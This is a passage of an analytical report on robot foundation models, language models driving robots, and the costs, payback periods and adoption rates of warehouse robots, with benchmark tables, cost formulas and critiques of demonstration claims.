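1. Developers start with a model that has learned from pictures and text, so it already connects the word "bracket" with the look of one.
2. They train it on recordings of many tasks, often from many robots. Each recording pairs camera images and an instruction with the movements that followed.
3. They add demonstrations of the task they want done. Someone steers the robot through it by remote control hundreds of times, as Holson explained to Scientific American.

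In its simplest form, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this sum as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \big\lVert a_t - f_\theta(o_t, \ell) \big\rVert^2$$

Here o is what the robot's cameras and joint sensors register at time t, ℓ is the instruction, a is the movement the operator made, and f is the movement the model would make.

If half the operators reached around a bottle on the left and half on the right, a model that learns the average of their movements will send the robot straight into the bottle. Many current models therefore learn a range of good movements and choose one. Small errors can also take the robot into positions that no demonstration covers, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Recordings of operators recovering from mistakes help with this.

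The model produces a short stretch of movement, then uses new camera images to produce the next. Longer jobs often need a second model for planning. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes such a pair at Google DeepMind, in which one model plans the steps and tracks progress over several minutes while the other moves the robot. Figure has used OpenAI's models for similar planning, according to Epoch AI.

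Developers hope that each new task will need only new demonstrations, not a new machine. Parada reports that a smaller Google model can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. At one minute each, 200 examples would take a little over three hours to record. The 2,535 demonstrations for the bag-packing robot at Siemens would take about 42 hours at that pace, far less time than designing a machine.

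But the Siemens robot still failed with many of its bags. Demonstrations may get a robot to work most of the time quite cheaply, and much of the remaining cost then goes to testing it and removing the last failures. This is probably why Nomagic backs up its new model with older software that catches errors.

### Car parts at Mercedes-Benz

The strongest recent factory result comes from Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik. It moved loose metal brackets from bins to containers in the order needed for assembly. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the tests took place on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A planning model tracked the work, and a second model controlled the arms and hands. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the second model as Google DeepMind's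 most capable of its kind.

Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of more training had improved performance markedly and that little of it was lost on the real line, according to 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026). That is fast, but it doesn't include the years spent on the robot and the underlying model.

The 96% success rate is hard to interpret because Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the speed of the line, as 凤凰网科技 points out in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). It could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 480 in 500. By the usual statistical standard, the true failure rate could be as high as about 18% in the first case and about 6% in the second.

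A robot's success rate also depends on whether a success means placing one part or filling a whole container. A robot that places each bracket correctly 96% of the time fills only 66% of ten-bracket containers without a mistake. To fill 96% of containers correctly, it must place 99.6% of brackets correctly, which is close to what a factory could use.

The brackets are rigid, and the robot had extra training on exactly this job. Results on more general tasks are lower. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives company figures for the previous model, released in July, on the same type of humanoid:

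| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Picking up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking up from a table | 68.4% |
| Picking up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Ziplock bag task | 40% |

The version of the robot in the first three rows had different hands from the one in the last two. The robot failed more than half the time at picking objects up from the floor, which is a routine part of warehouse work.

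The November model is considerably better than its predecessors. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. Scores from the summer may therefore already understate what the robot can do. The gains are also uneven, so its results with brackets don't show how well it would handle bottles.

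### Language models in control

A newer approach uses no demonstrations. A general language model receives camera images, writes commands or computer code to move the robot, looks at the result and corrects itself. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. On the fifth version, the model produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

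Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is a much more systematic test. Each language model controlled a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

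The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. In all ten of its attempts at one task, Astra fitted a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model, including Astra, always walked to its goal without knocking packages out of place. But together the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. These tasks have some of the usual signs that a job will be hard for robots, such as tight spaces and soft objects. Astra's ten successes at the conveyor are encouraging, but a robot that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

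量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on a test by XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, in which real two-armed robots attempted each of 16 tasks 30 times. People labelled the failed grasps and collisions. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model to spread out a T-shirt in this test, after 143 attempts by others had failed. Its score was lower than in the simulation, but the tasks were different, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder real objects are to handle.

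*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compares a language model with conventional control software on the same two-armed robot. On a test of selecting the right object, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time and the conventional software 30%. Astra's success depended heavily on how it controlled the robot. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded 25% of the time, even though the test was easier. Toropov works for Toloka, which sells data and testing services to AI developers and so benefits from interest in such experiments, though the low score does not obviously promote its business.

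Anthropic also found that results depend on how the model is connected to the robot. Language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move. This division of labour makes sense for a warehouse, where a language model can infer that a leaking bottle must not go into the tote and a faster model can move the arm.

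Speed is the main obstacle to using language models alone. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* mentions long delays between commands, because the models run slowly and the data has to travel over the internet. A box on a conveyor would keep moving during these delays. Each attempt in Toropov's test also cost about $5, about what a hand mover earns in sixteen minutes.

Developers of specialised robot models now face serious competition from language models, which hold the first two places in the ranking kept by Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that for 43% of the tasks on five benchmarks, the best system for the task succeeds at least 80% of the time. A robot that fails one time in five would still need constant help in a warehouse.

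### New objects and unfamiliar places

Warehouses get new products every week, so a model that can only repeat its demonstrations is of little use. Developers therefore test their robots on objects and in rooms that were not in the training data. In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in unfamiliar homes, where it tidied kitchens and bedrooms. With training data from about 100 places, it did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained in that home. The variety of places mattered, so a supplier with recordings from many warehouses should have an advantage over one with the same hours of recordings from a single building.

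*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model from the same company as a generalist with "emergent capabilities", meaning skills that its developers did not train directly. Such skills would help with rare events such as a torn label. However, they come with no record of how often they fail, so operators would have to measure this at their own sites.

### Humanoids in paid work

Companies use the word "deployment" for very different things. In a proof of concept, engineers show that a robot can do the task at all, usually with specialists standing by. In a pilot, the robot does real work for a limited time so that the customer can measure its speed and failures. In regular operation, the customer pays for the work, relies on it and plans staffing around it. The Mercedes-Benz project is a proof of concept, even though it took place on working production lines.

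Figure's humanoids at the BMW plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them in a fixture for welding. In November 2025, Figure reported that they had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, on ten-hour weekday shifts. Figure's targets, which are not measured results, included correct placement of more than 99% of parts and no interventions during a shift. The company later retired these robots in favour of a newer model, so the project is best seen as a long pilot.

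Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, has been in regular operation for longer. In June 2024, the logistics company GXO agreed to pay for Digit robots over several years at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. The humanoids lift totes from mobile robots and put them on a conveyor. In November 2025, Agility announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there.

This averages fewer than 300 totes a day over 17 months of five-day weeks. A person moving one every 20 seconds would need about an hour and a half a day. A robot can therefore have a paying customer and a long contract while doing very little work. The calculation doesn't show how fast Digit can work, because it may have spent much of its time waiting for totes.

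The totes also make Digit's job easier because they are all rigid and the same shape. Agility has kept the robot in a work area separated from people. This area takes up floor space, and the robot can't leave it to help at the packing bench. On Anthropic's scale, the work area is closer to E1 than to E2, even though it is inside an ordinary warehouse.

Both records are a year old, and development has been fast since then. An assessor should ask Agility and Figure for current data, especially the number of interventions per shift and how close people may come to a moving robot.

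### Legs, wheels and special machines

Parada makes the usual case for humanoids, that "the world is built for human movements." People reach, bend and balance in tight spaces, and a machine with a similar body could do the same without changes to the building. It could also switch between jobs.

This second advantage could matter a lot at a small site. Suppose a warehouse has three hours of unloading, three hours of carrying totes and two hours of packing each day. A special machine for unloading would stand idle for at least 21 hours a day. A humanoid that did all three jobs at half a person's speed would need 16 hours, so it could still finish within the day if the orders can wait.

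However, no humanoid has yet shown that it can do all three jobs reliably, and speed matters more at a busy site. In an hour, Stretch unloads about 500 cases, Amazon's stowing robots handle 224 items, and Figure's humanoids at BMW handle 72 parts. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but it's clear why a site that unloads cases all day would prefer a specialized machine like Stretch. Parada acknowledges that Google's robots still need to move faster.

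When a fault cuts the power, a robot on a broad wheeled base usually stops, while one on two legs may fall over with its load. This makes an emergency stop much harder to design for a legged robot and is a good reason to keep people at a distance. Legs also need energy just to stand still. They let a robot step over obstacles and climb stairs, but warehouse floors are mostly flat. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* similarly states that wheeled robots excel indoors and that humanoids may be better on uneven ground.

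Supporters of humanoids can reply that a human-like body makes training easier because the robot can copy movements from videos of people. Figure's tests in unfamiliar homes partly support this, since adding such videos to the training data greatly increased the share of tasks its robot finished. Supporters can also argue that one design for many customers could be mass-produced cheaply, but this depends on how many customers find it useful.

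The strongest argument against legs is that the models that make robots more flexible also work on robots without them. Google's previous model succeeded 74.2% of the time at general picking and placing with two fixed arms and simple grippers, about as often as the humanoid did when picking from a shelf. A site can therefore get much of the flexibility from two arms on a wheeled base, which some companies also call a humanoid.

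For steady work in large volumes, a specialized machine is still the best choice. Where the tasks change during the day and the floor is flat, a wheeled robot with two arms looks more promising than one with legs. Legs make the most sense at sites with steps or ramps that the owner can't remove, and few warehouses have these.

### What to ask about a demonstration video

- How many attempts did the robot make, and does the video show all of them? A single good run may have followed twenty bad ones.
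- Were the objects and the room in the training data? If so, the supplier should repeat the test with products from the site's own shelves, including some that arrived that week.
- At what speed does the video play? At four times normal speed, a robot that seems to move a tote every 10 seconds really takes 40. A clock or a walking person in the picture makes this easy to check.
- Did anyone control the robot remotely, even for part of the task? Remote control shows what the arms and hands are capable of, but not what the software can do.
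- How often did someone step in, and for how long? This includes putting a dropped item back, restarting the software and arranging the objects before each attempt.
- What counted as a success? A bottle that ends up in the box may be upside down or have a cracked lid.

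## Working out when a robot costs less than a worker

A robot that does well in a fair test may still cost more than the people it would replace. Published figures for a robot's cost vary so widely that they are hard to interpret without knowing what they cover. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich with Chaddha, 2026) compares three of them. The consultancy Roland Berger gives $2 an hour for a humanoid, the bank JPMorgan gives $10 to $12, and reports on early industrial deployments give more than $35. The $2 figure covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself.

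### The cost of an hour's work

A fair comparison includes everything the site pays for and divides it by the work the robot gets done. Let P be the purchase price, I the cost of integration (fitting the robot into the building, its conveyors and its software), L the years of service, M the yearly cost of maintenance, and H the hours the robot works in a year. Each of those hours also uses energy costing e and takes up a share σ of a person's time for oversight. If a worker costs w an hour, including benefits, and the robot does v times as much in an hour as that worker, the robot's cost for one worker-hour of output is

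$$c = \frac{1}{v}\left(\frac{(P+I)/L + M}{H} + e + \sigma w\right)$$

The robot is cheaper if c is less than w.

Buyers often underestimate the cost of integration. Fornino (2021) divides the total cost of a typical spot-welding robot in American car factories into four parts, each less than half of the total, so the robot itself costs less than everything else needed to put it to work. A warehouse machine designed for quick installation, such as Stretch, should need less integration.

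The example below uses Minevich's price and service life for an industrial robot. The maintenance rate comes from *ROI Robot System Value Calculator*, an online tool for buyers. The other inputs are assumptions.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Purchase price | $90,000 |
| Integration | $90,000 (assumed equal to the price) |
| Service life | 5 years |
| Maintenance | 5% of the price, or $4,500 a year |
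| Energy | $0.20 an hour (assumed) |
| Oversight | One person for ten robots (assumed) |
| Worker, including benefits | $30 an hour |

The fixed costs are $36,000 a year for the robot and its integration plus $4,500 for maintenance. Over 2,000 hours a year, roughly one shift, that is $20.25 an hour. Energy and oversight add $3.20, so a robot as fast as a person costs about $23 an hour. Minevich estimates about $12 an hour for the same robot, but he includes only $3 an hour for everything except the purchase price.

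### More shifts, slower robots

The next table shows how the cost of one worker-hour of output changes with the robot's hours and speed. The worker still costs $30.

| Hours a year | As fast as a person | Half as fast | A quarter as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $23 | $47 | $94 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $13 | $27 | $53 |
| 6,000 (three shifts) | $10 | $20 | $40 |

Minevich argues that a robot's schedule matters more than its price, and the table largely supports him. A half-speed robot costs far more than a person on one shift but slightly less on two. Speed matters even more than the schedule, because halving it doubles the cost of energy and oversight per unit of work as well as the fixed costs, while halving the hours doubles only the fixed costs. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker, which puts them in the table's middle column.

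Running a robot for more shifts can't make it cheaper than a worker if it needs too much oversight. If a robot works at half a person's speed and takes up half of someone's time, the wages for oversight equal the wages it saves. The robot would then save no money even if it were free.

Other assumptions can change the result just as much. The online calculator spreads costs over 20 years and lists no separate cost for integration or oversight. On that basis, the same robot would cost less than $5 an hour on one shift. Twenty years may be reasonable for a palletising arm that stacks identical cases, but it is hard to believe for a humanoid, because Figure has already retired the ones it used at BMW. The example also ignores interest. At 8% a year, financing the robot and its integration would add about $4.50 an hour on one shift.

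The result also depends on how much the worker costs. The $30 an hour is close to the benchmark that Agility, the maker of Digit, uses for a worker with benefits. Median pay for hand laborers and material movers is $18.38 an hour, or about $26 if benefits and payroll taxes add 40%. At $26, the half-speed robot on two shifts only breaks even.

### When the robot can't handle everything

Suppose a task takes people 4,000 hours a year and costs $120,000 in labor. A robot that works as fast as a person takes over some of the goods, and people handle the rest at their usual speed.

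| Share of goods the robot handles | Yearly cost of the task |
|---|---|
| 100% | $53,000 |
| 80% | $75,000 |
| 60% | $96,000 |
| 40% | $118,000 |
| 20% | $139,000 |

The robot saves money only if it handles more than about 38% of the goods, because it has fixed costs however little it does. The true threshold is probably higher, because the goods it leaves for people tend to be awkward and take longer to handle. If those goods turn up throughout the day, someone also has to be there for the whole shift anyway.

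### Leasing a robot

A lease turns most of the fixed costs into a monthly bill. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, reports that Agility leases its Digit robot for about $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus a one-off deployment fee of $25,000. Spread over five years, the fee adds $5,000 a year to lease payments of about $102,000.

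With the robot working one shift, 40 hours a week, this comes to about $51 an hour. With two ten-hour shifts a day, six days a week, it comes to about $17. If a worker costs $30.50 an hour, Agility's benchmark, the lease pays off from about 68 hours a week. If a worker costs $26 an hour, it pays off from about 80 hours.

These figures assume that Digit does as much in an hour as a person. Agility hasn't published how many totes Digit moves in an hour, and its contracts set a separate target for each customer. If it took two Digits to match one worker, they would cost $34 an hour even on the two long shifts, which is more than the $30.50 benchmark.

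A leased robot costs the same whether or not it has work to do. At GXO's warehouse in Georgia, Digit moved about 100,000 totes in 17 months. Leasing even one robot for that long at today's price would have cost about $1.50 per tote. A person moving one tote every 20 seconds would have cost about 17 cents per tote, but only if the site had other work for that person the rest of the day.

Agility expects its next robot to be cheaper, at roughly $400,000 over five years, according to Minevich's account of the company's stock-market filing. That works out to about $40 an hour on one shift or $20 on two. The robot would become cheaper than a worker at about 2,700 hours of use a year, or 52 hours a week. The cost estimate is a forecast by the company that sells the robot, and it may not cover the same things as the lease.

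Leasing of humanoids is still a very small business. Agility had $1.78 million in sales in 2025, equivalent to leasing out about 17 robots for a full year. Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026) reports an operating loss of nearly $140 million for that year and more than $300 million in conditional orders for the next robot. Much of the loss presumably went into development, but today's lease price still may not cover Agility's cost of supplying and supporting a robot. The orders depend on milestones Agility hasn't yet reached, so they show interest in a cheaper and better Digit more than satisfaction with the current one.

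A lease is most useful for limiting the customer's losses if a robot performs poorly, provided the customer can end the contract early. Minevich would go further and have suppliers sell completed work instead of robots. If a site paid per tote moved, the supplier would bear most of the cost of slow work, breakdowns and idle hours. The site could also easily compare the price per tote with a wage.

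### What Anthropic's 0.3% measures

Anthropic compared the costs of robots and workers across the whole American economy. Measured by working time, robots can do 34% of job tasks, but Anthropic found them cost-competitive for only 0.3%. Robots are therefore cheaper than people for less than 1% of the hours they could work.

The translator 中村 (2026) explains in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* that Anthropic estimated the yearly cost of having robots do as much work as one person. Much like the formula above, the estimate includes purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human oversight. It is based on today's robots, including those designed for a single job, so a cheap humanoid that doesn't exist yet can't lower it.

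Whether a robot costs less than a welder depends largely on how much of the job it has to do. 최 reports that robotic welding costs five times as much as a welder when the cost includes surrounding work, such as moving parts and checking quality. Yet car factories have used spot-welding robots for decades, because other machines bring each car body to the robot in the right position and the robot only has to weld.

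Packing is one of the tasks where a robot is likely to cost less than a worker. Robots can do 97% of the work, so little is left that would need expensive extra machines or a person. For example, Amazon considered boxing machines in 2019 that cost $2 million for two. Removing 24 jobs at $26 an hour would save about $1.3 million a year, which would recover the purchase price in about a year and a half, not counting maintenance and cardboard. But this only works for a large warehouse with a steady flow of suitable orders.

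If robot prices fell by 20%, the share of working time in which robots are cost-competitive would rise from 0.3% to about 0.8%. Assuming the cut applies to the whole cost, the added 0.5% or so consists of tasks for which robots now cost between 1 and 1.25 times as much as people. Small price cuts can matter a lot for these tasks, even though Anthropic expects the total share to take 40 years to reach 10% if prices keep falling as they have in the past.

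### Why warehouses already have so many robots

The 0.3% figure conflicts less than it seems to with Amazon's million robots and the Stretch machines that unload trailers every day.

With roughly 160 million people employed in the United States, 0.3% of working time corresponds to about 480,000 full-time jobs, not many fewer than the country's 555,500 hand packers. All the Stretch robots in the world could do only a small fraction of this work.

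More importantly, the estimate covers only work that people still do. When robots take over a task completely, workers stop reporting it in surveys and employers stop hiring for it, so it drops out of the total. In a warehouse where robots bring the shelves to workers, for example, nobody is paid to walk to the shelves any more. If firms automated every task as soon as robots became cheaper, the cost-competitive share would always be close to zero, however many robots were in use. So the 0.3% is better read as the share of work that robots could do more cheaply but haven't yet taken over.

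Firms also redesign the work, which a comparison based on existing jobs can easily miss. If robots carry the shelves to a picker, the picker no longer has to walk and can do the work of up to two people. The owner pays to automate only the walking, which is the easy part of the job, and keeps a person for the rest. Pricing the machines needed to do the whole job would make automation look too expensive.

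Scale also makes robots cheaper per hour of work. Amazon can develop its traffic software once and use it at hundreds of sites, and its robots have work for most of the day. A firm with one warehouse and one shift pays more per hour for a similar machine. Robots can therefore be too expensive on average across employers even while the largest employers keep buying them. Rivière and Denain add that the tasks robots already do commercially, such as warehouse picking, are simpler ones for which purpose-built systems work well.

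Nor does every purchase have to save wages, since some firms buy robots to cope with staff shortages or prevent injuries.

Some evidence supports a low estimate. The Chinese company Unitree makes humanoids and could presumably use its own at cost, but according to its prospectus, assembly is "currently mainly manual". Chen (2026) calculates in *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever* that the company had about $50 of machinery for each of the almost 32,000 robots it made in 2025. In the motor building, he saw one or two new automated lines, and people working at old winding machines on the rest of the floor. But wages are lower in China than in the United States, so a similar American factory might automate more.

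The 0.3% is a rough estimate. According to 中村, Anthropic also relied on its model Claude for the working times and costs, and sometimes inferred what robots can do from similar tasks. Nobody measured the costs at working sites. The calculation also holds wages and job content fixed, while a real firm would rearrange the job around the robot. A 20% cut in prices more than doubles the share, so a 20% error in the estimated costs could shift the share by as much. The true figure could easily be 0.8% or 0.1%, but only far larger errors would bring it near 34%.

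### Nine months at MS Direct

Individual firms report much better results. A common measure is the payback period, the time a robot takes to save as much money as it cost. PYMNTS's *AI Solves the SKU Problem That Stalled Warehouse Automation* (2026) describes a robot from the German company Sereact that picks and packs orders for MS Direct, a Swiss logistics company. The robot handles about 1,500 single-item orders a day at a warehouse in Arbon, works through the night and paid for itself in about nine months. PYMNTS got the payback figure through the organisation MassRobotics, and MS Direct attributes the result partly to high Swiss labour costs.

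Nobody in this chain gives the purchase price, but we can check whether a nine-month payback is possible. If a person could pick and pack 100 such orders an hour, the robot would save 15 hours of work a day. At an assumed $45 an hour and 22 working days a month, that is about $134,000 in nine months. The claim is plausible if buying the robot, installing it and running it for those nine months cost no more than that. With American workers at $26 an hour, the same savings would take nearly 16 months, which most buyers would still consider good.

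The robot had several advantages that another site may lack:

- It handles single-item orders, so it doesn't have to fit several products into one package.
- An AutoStore system already brings it the bins. The payback period presumably leaves out the cost of that system.
- It works at night, when people are expensive or hard to find.

The robot also handles only a small part of the company's work. MS Direct moves more than 32 million items a year, or about 88,000 a day, so the robot's 1,500 single-item orders a day are less than 2% of the total. The next robot might take longer to pay for itself because it would have to handle harder orders or work fewer hours.

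The nine-month payback probably also excludes the cost of earlier attempts. MS Direct had already tested another picking robot, which failed because it couldn't recognise many of the more than 60,000 products in the warehouse. Customers and suppliers have much more reason to publish a payback period for a robot that worked than for one that failed. Reported paybacks are therefore good evidence that a robot can be worth buying under favourable conditions, but not of what a typical buyer should expect.

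To judge such a claim, a buyer should ask for the full price including integration, the hours of work saved minus the time spent on interventions, and the wage assumed. The buyer should also ask what happened to the workers' hours. If the site still pays the same people for the same shifts, it saves nothing unless they get more orders out.

### Small firms and abandoned projects

By most of these calculations, a robot costs more than a worker in a small warehouse with one shift. Leasing a Digit for 40 hours a week would cost about $43,500 a year more than employing a worker at Agility's own benchmark wage. Integration also costs more per parcel at a small site, because connecting a robot to the order software costs about the same whether the site ships 500 parcels a day or 50,000.

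Suppliers of collaborative robots (cobots), arms designed to work next to people, promise to solve this problem. *Collaborative Robots in the Workplace* describes their appeal as that a business can integrate them safely and cheaply, and change the setup itself, without the specialist knowledge that traditional robots require. It also notes that nobody has yet established best practices for integrating them. A small firm may save the integrator's fee, but its own staff may then spend time finding out what works, and that time is part of the robot's cost.

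Even large firms misjudge integration. Tesla spent months trying to build its Model 3 with far more automation than usual. Fornino recounts that installing the robots and adapting them to their tasks was harder than expected, and that Tesla hired thousands of workers to catch up with its orders. Elon Musk then admitted that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake." More recently, Amazon dropped Blue Jay within months. Buyers should allow for this risk. If one project in four fails completely, the other three must earn back the cost of all four, which adds a third to the investment behind each success.

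In Fornino's model, firms may also keep workers alongside robots even when the robots are cheaper for the same output. Suppose, for instance, that a warehouse needs extra capacity only for two months before Christmas. The $90,000 robot from the example would then work about 670 hours a year instead of 4,000, and its cost would rise from $13 to about $64 an hour. The owner would do better to buy enough robots for the ordinary months and hire temporary staff for the rush.

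## Measuring how fast exposure grows and where it may stall

A robot that costs too much today may be worth buying in ten years. How soon that happens depends on how fast robots become able to do new tasks, how fast they get cheaper, and how fast firms buy them. Forecasts often confuse these three rates.

| What changes | Recent rate | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| What robots can do | About 2% a year | Physical work that robots couldn't do before |
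| What robots cost | A fall of about 3% a year | The previous year's price |
| What firms buy | A rise of 24% in 2025 | The previous year's sales of professional service robots |

The percentages can't be compared directly, because each is a share of something different. Robot sales can rise by 24% in a year when robots hardly improve, because many firms haven't yet bought robots that already work.

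### Two percent of the remaining work

Anthropic estimated how robots' abilities have grown over the past 50 years, as well as what they can do now. Each year, robots became able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. Robots still can't do 26% of physical work in any setting. If the trend continues, the share U that remains after t years is

$$U_t = 26\% \times 0.98^{\,t}$$

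| Years from now | Physical work robots can't do | Physical work they can do | All working time they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 74% | 34% |
| 10 | 21% | 79% | 36% |
| 20 | 17% | 83% | 38% |
| 34 | 13% | 87% | 40% |

The remaining work halves about every 34 years. Exposure therefore grows by only about two percentage points of working time in the next decade.

We can check the rate by running the formula backwards. It implies that robots could already do 29% of physical work 50 years ago, which seems high for the mid-1970s. If the true share was close to zero, the rate must have averaged about 2.7% a year, which would halve the remaining work in 26 years. The 2% is therefore a rough average, but growth is still slow at the corrected rate.

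The 2% rate also misses much of the progress that matters to warehouses, because it counts a task only when robots first become able to do it, moving it from E0 to a higher level. Robots can already do 97% of packing work in some setting, so hardly any of it is left to count. A packing robot that now needs a purpose-built line might later work at an ordinary bench, which would move the task from E1 to E2. The rate wouldn't include this change, even though it could be worth a great deal to a warehouse owner.

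### What could break the trend

For most of the past 50 years, engineers made robots capable of new work one task at a time. An improvement in a robot foundation model or a language model can help with many tasks at once, so progress could speed up. If the amount of work robots can't yet do shrank by 4% a year, it would halve in 17 years, and at 8% a year it would halve in about eight.

Test results are improving quickly. In XDOF's tests with two-armed robots, the success rate of OpenAI's best model more than doubled in two months. In the first round of Anthropic's Project Fetch, teams of employees worked with a robot dog, some of them with help from Claude. In a later round, Anthropic found that Claude could largely do the work itself, and compared this with cybersecurity, where models first helped people and later worked mostly alone. But Claude still struggled to move a beach ball precisely,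 and none of the tasks required it to develop the low-level control of the robot's movements.

Better test results don't automatically raise exposure. If a robot's success rate at a task goes from 40% to 90%, the index may not change, because the task may already have been above E0. The tasks that remain at E0 are probably harder than average, since engineers have had decades to automate the easier ones.

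Demonstration videos may exaggerate recent progress. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, notes that there is no robot equivalent of ChatGPT for people to try, so they have to judge from videos, which can leave out the failures. This concern applies much less to tests that report every attempt, such as those by XDOF and Artificial Analysis, although neither tested robots in a working warehouse.

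Faster progress seems more likely than slower progress, but it will take years to confirm. If progress continued at the old rate, robots would still be unable to do 23.5% of physical work after five years, compared with 21.2% if the rate doubled. A slightly more generous rater could easily shift the total by more than this difference. Anyone who repeats the study should therefore score the old and new robots with the same language model and instructions.

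### Forty years until robots are cheaper for a tenth of the work

Robots are now cheaper than people for 0.3% of job tasks, measured by working time. Anthropic projects that this share will take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling at their past rate, which 최 puts at about 3% a year. At that rate, prices in 40 years would be about 30% of today's (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30).

If robots become competitive for a tenth of the work when their prices fall to 30% of today's level, as projected, they must now cost no more than about 3.4 times as much as people for that tenth. Most of the gain would come late. At 3% a year, prices take about seven years to fall by 20%, and robots would then be competitive for only about 0.8% of the work.

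Faster price falls would shorten the wait considerably:

| Yearly fall in prices | Years until the share reaches 0.8% | Years until it reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 | 40 |
| 5% | 4 | 24 |
| 10% | 2 | 12 |
| 20% | 1 | 5 or 6 |

The table assumes that the whole cost of using a robot falls, including integration and oversight, which may not get cheaper as fast as the machine does. For example, the $90,000 robot costs about $23 an hour on one shift. If its price and maintenance costs fell by 70% and everything else stayed the same, its hourly cost would fall by only about a third, to just under $16.

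Better performance could help more than lower prices. A robot that works twice as fast, with no extra running costs, does each job at half the cost. If prices fell by 3% a year, it would take 23 years to halve the cost. According to 中村, Anthropic accepts that mass production and better capabilities could narrow the gap, and it also calculated scenarios with faster progress. These scenarios keep wages and the content of jobs fixed. If wages rose by 1% a year relative to other prices, the 40 years would shrink to about 30.

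One company's plans suggest that robot prices could fall faster than they have in the past. Agility expects its next humanoid to cost about 25% less over five years than leasing a Digit does now, a drop that would take more than nine years at the historical rate. But the new robot isn't in regular use yet, and the two prices may not be fully comparable.

The 40-year estimate is therefore best read as the result of one assumption about prices. It could easily be 15 or 20 years if robots become both cheaper and faster. It also doesn't tell a warehouse owner when a particular task could be automated, because some tasks are already close to the point where a robot pays off. An Anthropic representative told 최 that physical automation will probably appear first in fields that already use robots, such as transport and logistics.

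### What sales figures show about installation

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's global association, collects sales figures from robot suppliers. IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) reports that suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. Most of these are mobile robots that move goods. The figure includes robots used outside warehouses, such as in factories.

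It is tempting to compare the 117,000 with earlier years:

| Year | Transport and logistics robots sold | Growth stated in that year's report |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nearly 113,000 | 35% |
| 2024 | 102,900 | 14% |

IFR reported sales of 113,000 robots for 2023 and 102,900 for 2024, yet its report for 2024 gives a rise of 14%. This can happen because the sample of suppliers changes between reports. For 102,900 to be a 14% increase, the suppliers in the 2024 sample must have sold about 90,000 robots in 2023. According to The Green Sheet's *Service robots see global growth boom* (2025), which reprints IFR's announcement, the 2024 figures come from 294 suppliers, and IFR strongly discourages comparing its yearly reports. The increase from 102,900 to 117,000 therefore doesn't show how fast the market grew in 2025.

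The sample may also leave out robots that companies build for themselves. Amazon's fleet of a million robots equals more than eight years of sales at the 2025 level.

Robot rental is growing faster than the market as a whole. Sales of transport and logistics robots rose by 14% in 2024, while The Green Sheet reports 42% growth for robots in this field that customers rent or subscribe to. This is a good sign for smaller firms, which often can't risk a large purchase, but customers can also return a rented robot after a disappointing year.

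Factories have used robots for much longer than warehouses have, and their figures suggest how slowly robots can be installed even once they can do the work. The world's factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. They installed more than 600,000 new ones, but the total rose by only about 410,000, so roughly three in ten of the new robots made up for old ones that went out of use. Sales figures for warehouse robots probably overstate fleet growth in the same way, particularly as the first large fleets age.

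South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 factory employees, Germany has 469, and the world average is 152, according to IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026). Manufacturers in most countries can buy much the same robots, so what robots can do can hardly explain why South Korea has seven times the average. Wages, industry mix and factory size are more likely explanations.

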